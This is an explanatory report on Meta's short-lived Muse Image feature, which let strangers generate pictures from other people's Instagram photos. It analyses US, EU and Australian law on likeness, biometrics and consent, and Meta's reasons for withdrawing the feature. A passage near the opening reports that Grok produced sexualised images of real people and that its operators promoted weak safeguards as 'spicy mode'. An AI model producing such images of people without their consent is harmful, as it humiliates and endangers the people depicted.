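Both companies let strangers make new pictures from people's posted photos without asking those people first. But Meta banned sexual images of real people from the start and excluded minors' accounts. Oregon's attorney general says that Grok's operators promoted its lack of safeguards as a feature called "spicy mode". Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Instagram users also had a switch, though an obscure one, of the kind that the attorneys general were demanding from X. Grok's record therefore can't show that Meta's filters failed, or would have failed if the feature had lasted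 longer.

The two tools also differed in who saw the images. Grok posted its images publicly, which spread the humiliation but let victims and researchers see what was happening. One woman who came across a sexualised image of herself told Grok to delete it immediately. Meta AI returned its images to the person who requested them. If the account-mention feature had produced a few hundred cruel images in July, outside researchers would have had no public stream in which to count them.

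## What the law says about using a person's face

American law gives people no general right to forbid pictures of themselves. Instead, separate laws protect the commercial value of a face, measurements of its shape, and intimate images. European law treats a recognisable photo as personal data. An account owner who wanted to sue over the account-mention feature would have needed a claim under one of these laws. The leading cases concern other products, such as a face-swapping app and Facebook's old photo-tagging tool, so applying them to the feature takes some inference.

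### California's right of publicity

Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. California's main statute on this right is section 3344 of its Civil Code. As reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, it applies to anyone who, without prior consent, knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", or to advertise or sell something. A parent or guardian must consent on a child's behalf.

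The injured person can sue for $750 or the actual damage, whichever is greater. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, an online guide to these laws, they can also claim profits from the use, but they must be "readily identifiable" in any photograph. The law isn't limited to celebrities, and the $750 minimum helps people whose faces have little market value.

California amended the section in 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 3344* (2026). The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB683* (2025) dealt with injunctions, or court orders to stop a use. Someone whose face is circulating online may want an injunction more than the money.

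The most useful case for judging the feature is *Young v. NeoCortext*. Kyland Young, a former reality-television contestant, sued the maker of Reface, an app that lets users replace celebrities' faces with their own in short clips. The free version stamped "made with reface app" on each clip, and a paid subscription removed the stamp. Young argued that the stamped clips used his likeness to advertise subscriptions and that the clips subscribers made were themselves paid products, according to the district court's opinion on FindLaw. He wanted to represent all Californians whose likeness had appeared in either kind of clip since 3 April 2021.

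NeoCortext tried to end the case early, but a district judge refused in September 2023, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld that decision in *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024).

The appeal judges found it plausible that NeoCortext knew it was using Young's likeness, because users could allegedly search Reface's clips for specific people. They also held that copyright law did not block the claim, because Young was protecting his likeness rather than a film or photograph. NeoCortext's remaining defence was that the clips had transformed his likeness into something new. California courts ask whether a likeness is raw material for an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. Since the clips allegedly showed Young in the roles that had made him known,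 the judges found that a jury could reasonably side with him.

Later courts do not have to follow this ruling. The court decided only that Young's allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, not that NeoCortext had broken the law.

### Who uses a likeness when a stranger writes the prompt

When a shop prints an actor's face on a mug, the shop is clearly using the actor's likeness. With the account-mention feature, it is less clear who used the likeness, because a stranger chose the person and the scene, while Meta supplied the photos and made the picture.

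The stranger would usually not be liable under section 3344, because a pirate picture sent to a few colleagues is neither a product nor an advertisement. But if a rival café owner made a poster with a generated picture of the café owner scowling at a customer, he would be using her likeness to sell coffee, and it would not matter that Meta's software had drawn the picture.

Meta's own liability is less certain. The reasoning in *Young* would help an account owner show that Meta knew whose likeness it was using, since a username identifies an account more precisely than a search for a name. Meta could reply that an automatic lookup doesn't mean the company knew. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide exactly how much a company must know.

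The commercial element would be harder to prove. Reface's visible stamp connected each clip to a subscription, but Meta's watermark is invisible, and Meta described no similar connection between an account-mention picture and a purchase. The owner would have to argue that her face was part of Meta's product, or that Meta used the availability of people's faces to attract users. Both arguments are possible, but *Young* doesn't establish either.

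Meta could also argue that the pictures were creative works. In *Hara v. Netflix*, a California appeal court ruled in March 2026 against a drag performer who said an animated series had copied her likeness. Fenwick's *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California* explains that the character appeared with four other drag queens in one short scene of a 10-episode series. In an account-mention picture, the named person was usually the main subject, which weakens the comparison. A pirate scene is still more inventive than a clip of a television contestant in his familiar role, so a court could rule for either side.

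Another possible defence is Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for material that other people provide. But the stranger provided only a sentence, and Meta's model made the picture. How Section 230 applies to generated content is unsettled.

Meta would probably point to its settings as evidence of consent. Section 3344 requires prior consent but not in writing, so a court would have to decide whether leaving a setting unchanged counts as consent.

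### Illinois and the measurement of faces

Illinois has a much stricter rule on permission. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a company collects this data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from it.

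If BIPA applied to the feature, Meta would have needed a written release from each person, and an Instagram setting that was on by default does not provide one. Meta's point that users could easily opt out would therefore be no defence.

But BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier. If Muse Image only used an account's photos as references, Meta would have a good argument that the act did not apply. If Meta's software compared faces across the account to identify the owner, it may have scanned their geometry. Companies have argued that scans made from photos are exempt too, but a federal court in Illinois rejected that reading in *Rivera v. Google* in 2017. The outcome could therefore depend on how Meta AI selected the photos, which Meta has not explained.

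Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue a company that violates their rights under the act. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that they need not show any further harm. A company that scanned faces without permission could therefore be sued even if it blocked every abusive picture.

The act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if greater. Illinois courts used to treat each scan as a separate violation. Since August 2024, a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method. If a company negligently scanned 100,000 people ten times each, its minimum exposure would now be $100 million instead of $1 billion. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026) describes a ruling of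 1 April 2026 that extended this limit to cases already pending when the law changed.

Meta has paid large sums to settle claims over face data. It settled an Illinois class action about Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a tool that recognised people in photos, for $650 million. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate suit over voiceprints, also lists a 2023 settlement of $68.5 million for BIPA claims about Instagram. In 2024, Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims under that state's own biometric law. Vanian (2022) reported in *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting the ‘most intimate data’* that Texas had accused the company of collecting biometric data illegally and deceiving consumers. None of these settlements decided whether Meta had broken the law.

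Meta has also won a case brought by people without Facebook accounts, who sued because Tag Suggestions had processed their faces in other people's photos. The software turned each face into a string of numbers, called a face signature, and compared it with stored templates of Facebook users. Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users* reports that the Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that face signatures are not biometric identifiers under BIPA. The court reasoned that the act covers only data that can identify someone, and Facebook could not identify a non-user from a face signature.

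An account owner would be in a stronger position than those non-users, because the stranger's prompt already linked her photos to her username. A friend in the background of her photos would be in a weaker position. Meta had no need to identify him, so even if its software measured his face, the company could argue that the measurements did not reveal who he was.

Meta has tried to avoid BIPA through its terms of service, under which California law governs disputes. In February 2026, a federal judge in southern Illinois refused to apply that clause in a case about Facebook Messenger filters. According to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026), she found that enforcing the clause would violate fundamental Illinois policy. She later referred a choice-of-law question to the appeals court, as Beecher Local's *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics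 suit over Messenger filters* (2026) reports, so her ruling may not be final.

### The class action over Muse Image and NameTag

On 4 September 2026, two families filed a proposed class action against Meta in the federal court for northern Illinois (case 1:26-cv-10773). AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* identifies them as Francisco Alvarez and his son, from Illinois, and Jeremy Wahl and his daughter, from California. The suit is mainly about training and face data, not the withdrawn feature.

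The families' lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say Meta trained Muse Image and an older image model, Emu, on Facebook and Instagram photos without the required notice or consent. They allege that this training created and stored biometric information about the people in the photos. Sumsub, an identity-verification company, reports in *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) that the families argue in their complaint that the models retain facial information in their mathematical representations.

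Meta has disclosed that it trained on public posts, so the dispute is over whether that training produced biometric data. A single photo barely changes a model, yet the families would have to show that the trained model contains something like a scan of a particular face. If the model could accurately draw an obscure person from a name alone, that would be good evidence for them. The account-mention feature doesn't demonstrate this ability, because Meta AI supplied the person's photos with each request.

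Users of Lensa, an app that makes portraits from selfies, made a similar argument in a lawsuit described in Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*. They alleged that the app's maker had extracted their facial geometry and used it to train its model without following BIPA's rules.

One of the families' claims is closer to the account-mention feature. They allege that Meta can extract and store biometric information when someone submits a picture of a face in a prompt. The proposed classes therefore include people whose images someone uploaded to Meta's AI models in prompts, as well as people whose images appeared on Facebook or Instagram, from 4 September 2021 onwards. But Meta AI fetched the photos itself for account mentions, so the words "uploaded to" may not fit.

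The families are suing under BIPA, section 3344, California's judge-made right of publicity, and the privacy right in the state's constitution. They want damages and a court order to stop the practices.

The complaint also concerns NameTag, an unreleased facial-recognition system for Meta's smart glasses. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) says that Wired revealed the system in June, after inactive code for it turned up in the Meta AI app. The software would turn a face seen through the glasses into a numerical signature, or faceprint, and compare it with faceprints on the wearer's phone. The families allege that Meta also made faceprints from Facebook and Instagram photos so that the glasses could identify people. Unlike the account-mention feature, which produced a face from a username, NameTag would identify a person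 from their face.

Meta says the suit is "without merit" and that the company has been open about how it uses people's information to build AI. InternetUA's *Фото мільйонів людей в Instagram могли використати в Meta* (2026) carries a longer statement in Ukrainian, in which Meta adds that it has not shipped NameTag to consumers or made a final decision about it. Sumsub reports that Meta has also denied building a central database of faces.

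Where the faceprints are stored could decide part of the case. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) explains an August ruling by the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Illinois. The case concerned Samsung's Gallery app, which made face templates that stayed on users' phones. The court held that BIPA requires a company to have some control over the data, and the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing that Samsung had such control.

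Meta could argue that NameTag's faceprints were likewise under the wearer's control. But AV Club, citing Wired, reports that Meta had set up the phone's database to receive updates from the company. The Samsung ruling also would not cover faceprints that Meta made from photos on its own servers, as the families allege, or any face scans it made on its servers for account mentions.

By 10 November 2026, Meta had asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss, on two grounds, a proposed class action about facial data and AI training, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. The article's summary doesn't name the case, but the court and claims match this one.

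Meta argued first that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their specific photos. This is a real difficulty, but Meta is partly responsible for it, because its public summary of training data is too vague to show whether their photos were used. If a judge accepted the argument at this stage, people would need proof that only Meta has.

Meta also argues that it is exempt from BIPA because it has a financial-services subsidiary. The act does not apply to "a financial institution or an affiliate of a financial institution" that is subject to a federal law on financial privacy. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) describes cases in which courts applied this exemption to a university that lent money to students and to a company that verified callers' voices for a financial firm. Another court refused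 at an early stage to apply it to a company that called itself a leader in entertainment software.

The Seventh Circuit has since applied the exemption to Nuance, which supplied voice identification to a financial firm, as ISBA's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) reports. Nuance's lawyers, Jenner & Block (2026), describe the ruling as covering vendors whose authentication work is closely tied to a financial institution's operations. Muse Image does no such work, so Meta has to rely on the word "affiliate". The statute's text gives Meta some support, but it is unclear whether the affiliate must itself be subject to the financial-privacy law. If owning a payments business were enough, a technology company could exempt all its products from BIPA by setting one up, which Illinois legislators are unlikely to have intended.

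### Data protection in Europe and Australia

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, including any photo that shows a recognisable person. It covers the friends in an account owner's photos as well as the owner. People can complain to a data-protection authority or sue for compensation, and authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Ireland's authority takes the lead in regulating Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin.

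Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six lawful bases to use personal data. One is consent, but the regulation's preamble rules out consent by "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity". Leaving an Instagram switch untouched would therefore not count as consent.

An opt-out rule can still be legal in Europe. A company can also use personal data if it needs the data for its legitimate interests and people's own interests don't outweigh the company's. People can then object. Meta relies on this legal basis to train AI on European adults' public posts, and in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to block the training.

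The same argument would have been harder to make for account mentions. Offering a creative tool is a legitimate aim, but Your likeness suggests that Meta could have pursued it using only the faces of people who had enrolled. The balancing test also considers what people could reasonably expect when they shared their data, and few could have expected this use. Meta would also have had to tell people about this use, and a help page might not have been enough.

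Article 25 of the GDPR also bars a company's default settings from making personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without action by the person the data is about. Meta could argue that account owners took that action when they made their accounts public. That argument depends on whether permission to view a photo extends to making new pictures from it.

Under the GDPR, as in Illinois, a stricter rule might apply if Meta had measured faces. The GDPR treats photos as biometric data only when a company processes them by special technical means that can identify a person. If the purpose is to identify someone, the company usually needs explicit consent. The GDPR might not apply to the stranger who typed the prompt, because it exempts purely personal activity, but that exemption doesn't cover the company providing the tool.

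It is unclear how far the feature operated in Europe. Engadget found the reuse option switched on in France, which suggests that Meta had prepared European accounts for the feature, and perhaps that Americans could already name them in prompts, but doesn't prove that such prompts would have worked. If they did work, the GDPR would probably have applied, since it covers the processing of personal data connected with a company's European offices even when the computers are elsewhere.

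The EU's AI Act would not have helped the account owner. Article 50 requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images and those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, but a correctly labelled picture of someone who never agreed to it would still comply. These duties also began to apply only on 2 August 2026, more than three weeks after Meta withdrew the feature, and EU lawmakers gave generators already on the market a few extra months to add the marks. The duties are relevant to Muse Image, which remains in use.

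Australia's privacy regulator declined to discuss individual complaints, but its comment about consent for "secondary uses" reflects a rule in Australian privacy law. An organisation that collected personal information for one purpose generally needs consent to use it for another, unless the purposes are related and the person would reasonably expect the new use. Meta's case in Australia would again depend on what people expected when they posted their photos.

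### The Take It Down Act and the NO FAKES Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people, including realistic AI fakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces that duty.

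The act was therefore fully in force when Meta launched the feature. It would have applied if someone had used an account mention to make a fake sexual image and then posted it. Making the image would not have been enough, because the act's main offence is publishing or threatening to publish one. The act would not have covered the pictures of the pirate, the rats in the café kitchen or the unwanted wedding, because none of them is intimate as the act defines the word.

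The NO FAKES Act is a broader proposal that has not become law. It would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas (highly realistic computer-generated versions) of their voice or likeness. Members of both houses of Congress reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

The bill does not require a replica to be sexual or damaging, so it could cover a realistic pirate picture that someone posted publicly without permission. It probably would not cover a cartoon pirate or a picture that its maker kept private. The bill also has exceptions for parody, satire, news and commentary.

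Meta's own liability would be harder to establish. The NO FAKES Act targets products and services primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, and Muse Image has many other uses. The account-mention feature on its own was closer to that description, though Meta could say it designed the feature for friends and collaborators. Even if the bill covered the feature, it would fall short of Public Citizen's demand that companies get consent before using anyone's likeness in an AI product.

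## What Meta withdrew, what it kept, and why it gave way

Meta removed the account-mention feature on 10 July, although no court or regulator had publicly ordered it to. Its only published explanation is a four-sentence update at the top of its launch announcement, so any account of why it gave way so quickly relies mostly on timing and on what Meta stood to lose.

### What Meta said and left out

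Meta began the update by calling account mentions "one way" to generate images in Meta AI. It then described its good intentions, reported the criticism and said that it had edited the article.

Meta wrote that it had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark", which, read literally, reports other people's judgement without saying whether Meta shares it. The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos* treats the sentence as an admission, and PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising, thinks Meta said plainly that the feature had missed the mark. Removing the feature suggests that Meta took the complaints seriously. But Meta didn't say which complaint it accepted, and it could have dropped the feature while still believing that an opt-out rule was fair.

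Meta did not commit to asking for people's consent before it offers anything similar. It also didn't say that it had deleted the images people had already made. Photographers still had no answer about this three months later, according to Pixsy's *Meta's Muse Image and your Instagram photos* (2026), a guide from a company that tracks copies of pictures online. Meta did not disclose how many images people made or how many accounts the images drew on, according to PPC Land.

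Nor did Meta promise that the feature would stay away. "No longer available" describes the situation on 10 July and leaves the future open.

### Withdrawal or pause

Some news outlets called the move a pause. WDBO's *Meta backtracks on Instagram AI photo use* used the word on 11 July and attributed it to The New York Times. Two days later, Davison (2026) wrote in *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training* that Meta had "paused" the feature, and then that it had been switched off. But Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported for Reuters that Meta was "discontinuing" it, and the law firm CMS used the same word.

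"Discontinued" is closer than "paused" to what Meta said about account mentions, because Meta did not say it intended to bring them back, though the word doesn't necessarily mean the removal is permanent. When Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities) earlier in 2026, it did say the change was temporary while it reviewed and rebuilt the feature, according to Digital Watch's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*.

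As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the feature would return. Pixsy still described the feature as gone when it updated its guide on 20 October. The nearest equivalent is "Your likeness", which requires the other person's permission.

In September Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that carries out tasks for people (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). It is a separate product from Muse Image, and its launch did not bring account mentions back, though the similar names may lead some people to think it did.

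### What stayed in service

Meta removed the account-mention feature but kept nearly everything else. Quartz (2026) reported that people could still use Muse Image through WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, and that the new Instagram filters continued to work. Meta's edited announcement still included plans to bring the model to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers, although AdNews wrote that Meta "also planned" this, which could suggest that those plans had ended too.

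| Product or setting | Start | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Image in Meta AI | 7 July 2026 | Still available |
| More than 30 effects for Instagram Stories | 7 July 2026 | Still available |
| Image generation in WhatsApp chats with Meta AI | 7 July 2026, in a limited number of countries | Still available |
| Sharing and reuse setting | The switches covering AI features were appearing by 8 July 2026 | Still in Instagram on 20 October |
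| Muse Image for advertisers | Promised on 7 July for the following weeks | Meta went ahead and built it into its advertising tools |
| Muse Image for software developers | Apparently August 2026 | On sale at $0.01 an image |

The setting still matters because it also covers ordinary reuse, such as remixes. In July its heading mentioned "AI features at Meta", but Pixsy's October guide gives the heading as "Allow people to create with and reuse your content". Meta may have reworded it after the withdrawal, although Pixsy warns that menu names vary by country and app version.

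Meta also kept the @ sign. According to PPC Land, users can type it to bring photos they uploaded themselves into a new picture.

Social Media Today describes an image generator for advertisers, based on Muse Image, that restyles existing ads and makes still pictures from videos. Developers can also build the model into their own products at a cost of one cent per picture, and Meta advertises it to them for creating, editing and combining images. A developer could therefore offer an app that accepts photos of real people, but its users would have to supply the photos, as they did before July.

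### Hollywood and the users

Stan credits Hollywood with the reversal, and the timing fits, since Meta removed the feature the day after SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. Quartz reported that the union called the removal a "win". SAG-AFTRA and CAA also represent people Meta does business with. In 2024 Meta paid for the right to use the voices of Judi Dench, John Cena and other performers in Meta AI, and it may well want more such deals.

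But if famous people had been the whole problem, Meta could have excluded performers' accounts, as its software already did with some others, and left everyone else's available. Neither CAA nor SAG-AFTRA had demanded more than an opt-in rule. OpenAI faced pressure from both in October 2025, after people used Sora to imitate the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and it tightened its controls but kept the app running.

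Ordinary users objected before the agency and the union did, and Meta's word "feedback" covers all three groups. The public was already wary of AI. In a Pew survey cited by WDBO, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Meta could also see how many people were turning off reuse or making their accounts private. It has not released those figures, which would be the best available test of whether users' objections led it to withdraw the feature. A sharp rise in either would support that explanation, while a negligible rise would suggest that the anger was not widespread.

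Meta has ignored angry users before. In September 2024, hundreds of thousands of people, including some celebrities, shared a message saying Meta had no permission to use their posts for AI. The message had no legal force, and Meta kept training its models on public posts. Perhaps Meta gave way this time because anyone can imagine a stranger typing their username and getting a picture of them, while training is more abstract.

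It is hard to say whether performers or Instagram users in general had more influence on Meta's decision. Hannah Einbinder, a performer, complained to her followers as an Instagram user, and SAG-AFTRA addressed its advice to all Instagram users. Anyone at Meta following the criticism that week would have seen both groups' objections at the same time.

### Legal exposure

Meta had good reason to worry about the law. Before the withdrawal, PYMNTS called the feature a regulatory risk and recalled the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty against the company in 2019. The order that accompanied the penalty requires Meta to review the privacy risks of new products before launch and to get users' express consent for uses of face recognition that go materially beyond what it has already disclosed.

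Withdrawing the feature early also limited Meta's potential liability, because each additional day could have brought more people with a claim. If 100,000 Californians had proved right-of-publicity claims at the statutory minimum of $750 each, Meta would have owed them $75 million.

The legal explanation is doubtful because the law did not change between Tuesday and Friday. Meta's lawyers presumably examined the feature before launch, since the order requires a review, and approved it. The Decoder wrote that the feature probably would not have survived in Europe, but that would not explain why Meta ended it in the United States. Meta also kept training on public posts, the practice at the centre of the class action that two families filed in September. A company acting mainly out of fear of lawsuits might have been more cautious about that too.

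The protest could still have made the lawyers reconsider. A risk that looked acceptable when few people knew about the feature looks worse when a large union is telling everyone to "take action". Legal caution would also help explain the wording of the update, even if it didn't drive the decision. American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later improvement as proof that a company was at fault, but a company's own admission can be evidence against it. Meta could therefore remove the feature with little legal risk, but writing that it should have asked for consent would have been riskier.

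### The wider launch and the price of retreat

According to Quartz, Muse Image took over work that Meta had given to outside suppliers such as Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. Many headlines used the model's name for the feature that people hated, so the longer the protest went on, the more it hurt the reputation of a model that Meta was about to offer on Facebook and Messenger and sell to businesses.

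Meta had more to lose because advertisers also used its AI tools. PPC Land reports that more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements by the end of March 2026, double the number about four months earlier. Some of them had recent reasons to distrust Meta's default settings. In late June, the outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled its advertising account in an AI tool without its knowledge. The tool had deformed a bicycle in a product photo, and the picture ran on Instagram for about a week before REI noticed.

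Investors were also watching. Ralph Schackart, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, told CNBC that Meta needed "more proof points of both adoption and commercialization", according to PYMNTS. A long dispute over the use of strangers' faces would not have helped Meta sell the model.

Meta went ahead with its plans for advertisers, as this explanation would predict, but it would probably have done so even if advertising had played no part in the decision. No advertiser is publicly known to have threatened to leave over account mentions. PYMNTS considers the feature commercially valuable because Instagram connects billions of photos to known people, which independent image generators can't match. It also says brands could use the feature to make advertisements from a creator's profile without permission. Meta had not announced any such use, but if it had one in mind, giving up account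 mentions would have hurt the advertising plans that the withdrawal was supposed to protect.

Even so, the feature was easy to drop in July. It was three days old, so few people could have depended on it, and no business was paying for it. Meta had given it one paragraph in a long announcement, and Muse Image worked well without it. Removing it was also simpler than redesigning it. An opt-in version would have started with very few faces and closely resembled Your likeness, which may be why Meta didn't build one.

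Meta may have had little to lose by withdrawing the feature, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Meta presumably launched it for a reason and would have kept it if nobody had complained. The explanation would be much weaker if evidence showed that Meta had built later products around account mentions or expected them to bring many new users to Meta AI. Straight Arrow News asked whether Meta was responding to its customers or controlling the damage, but Meta could have been doing both.

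Public criticism most likely prompted the decision, and Meta probably made it within three days because the feature mattered little compared with the rest of the launch. The timing and the word "feedback" support the first claim, but the second is an inference from Meta's interests. Internal messages could disprove either claim, and some may become public if the court rejects Meta's attempt to have the September lawsuit dismissed.

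### Instagram's terms in December 2012

In 2012, a few months after Facebook bought it, Instagram had made a similar retreat within three days. On 17 December it published new terms of service that were to take effect in January. One clause said that businesses could pay Instagram to display users' names, likenesses and photos in connection with advertising, and that users would not be paid. Many people concluded that Instagram planned to sell their pictures, and National Geographic suspended its account.

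Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, replied on 18 December that the company did not intend to sell photos and blamed confusing language. Two days later he announced that Instagram would restore the advertising section of its original 2010 terms. He also said the company would finish designing its advertising products before asking users for permission.

Systrom gave a fuller explanation than Meta did in 2026, and he said openly that advertising was still coming. The first sponsored posts appeared in the United States in November 2013. The restored section already allowed Instagram to place advertisements beside users' content, so it gave them no veto. Other parts of the new terms went ahead, including a clause that sent most legal disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

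Instagram restored part of the disputed permission about five years after withdrawing it, but has never restored it in full. By 2018, its terms allowed it to show a person's username, profile picture and actions, such as likes, alongside sponsored content, again without payment. If someone liked a shoe company's advertisement, Instagram could tell that person's followers. This was narrower than the 2012 clause, which had covered users' photos in general, and it caused much less protest.

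### Face recognition after 2021

Facebook's retreat from face recognition was much larger. On 2 November 2021 the company, which had just renamed itself Meta, announced that it would stop recognising people automatically in photos and videos on Facebook and would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to the system.

PYMNTS attributes the closure to lawsuits and pressure from regulators. Meta cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. In the same announcement, it said face recognition could still be valuable for tasks such as verifying identity and preventing fraud.

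Meta returned to the technology for those purposes in October 2024. It began testing one tool that compared faces in suspected scam advertisements with public figures' profile photos, and another that let people recover a locked account with a video of their face. It planned to enrol about 50,000 public figures in the first test automatically, notify them and let them opt out. When Meta extended the scam protection to Britain and the European Union in 2025, it asked public figures there to opt in.

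These uses are easier to defend than the old system because they protect people from impersonation and theft. NameTag, the unreleased system for smart glasses, is closer to what Meta had given up. Meta declined to answer ten questions that WIRED sent before publishing its story about the software. Soon afterwards, Meta released a version of the Meta AI app that removed the face-recognition software and almost every other trace of the system. But Meta later said it had made no final decision, which suggests that it had not abandoned the idea.

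Meta behaved similarly in two well-known cases, though two cases can't establish a rule. It has not restored the 2012 clause in full or brought back automatic face recognition in Facebook photos, but it later used profile pictures in advertising and faces for identification, under narrower terms or for new purposes. A feature that lets strangers use any adult's public photos by default is therefore unlikely to return unchanged. A version limited to mutual followers, or to creators who work with advertisers, would be less surprising. It would also be easy to build, because Muse Image can still combine photos of people and the public posts are still on Instagram. The old face recognition system, by contrast, needed face templates that Meta promised in 2021 to delete.
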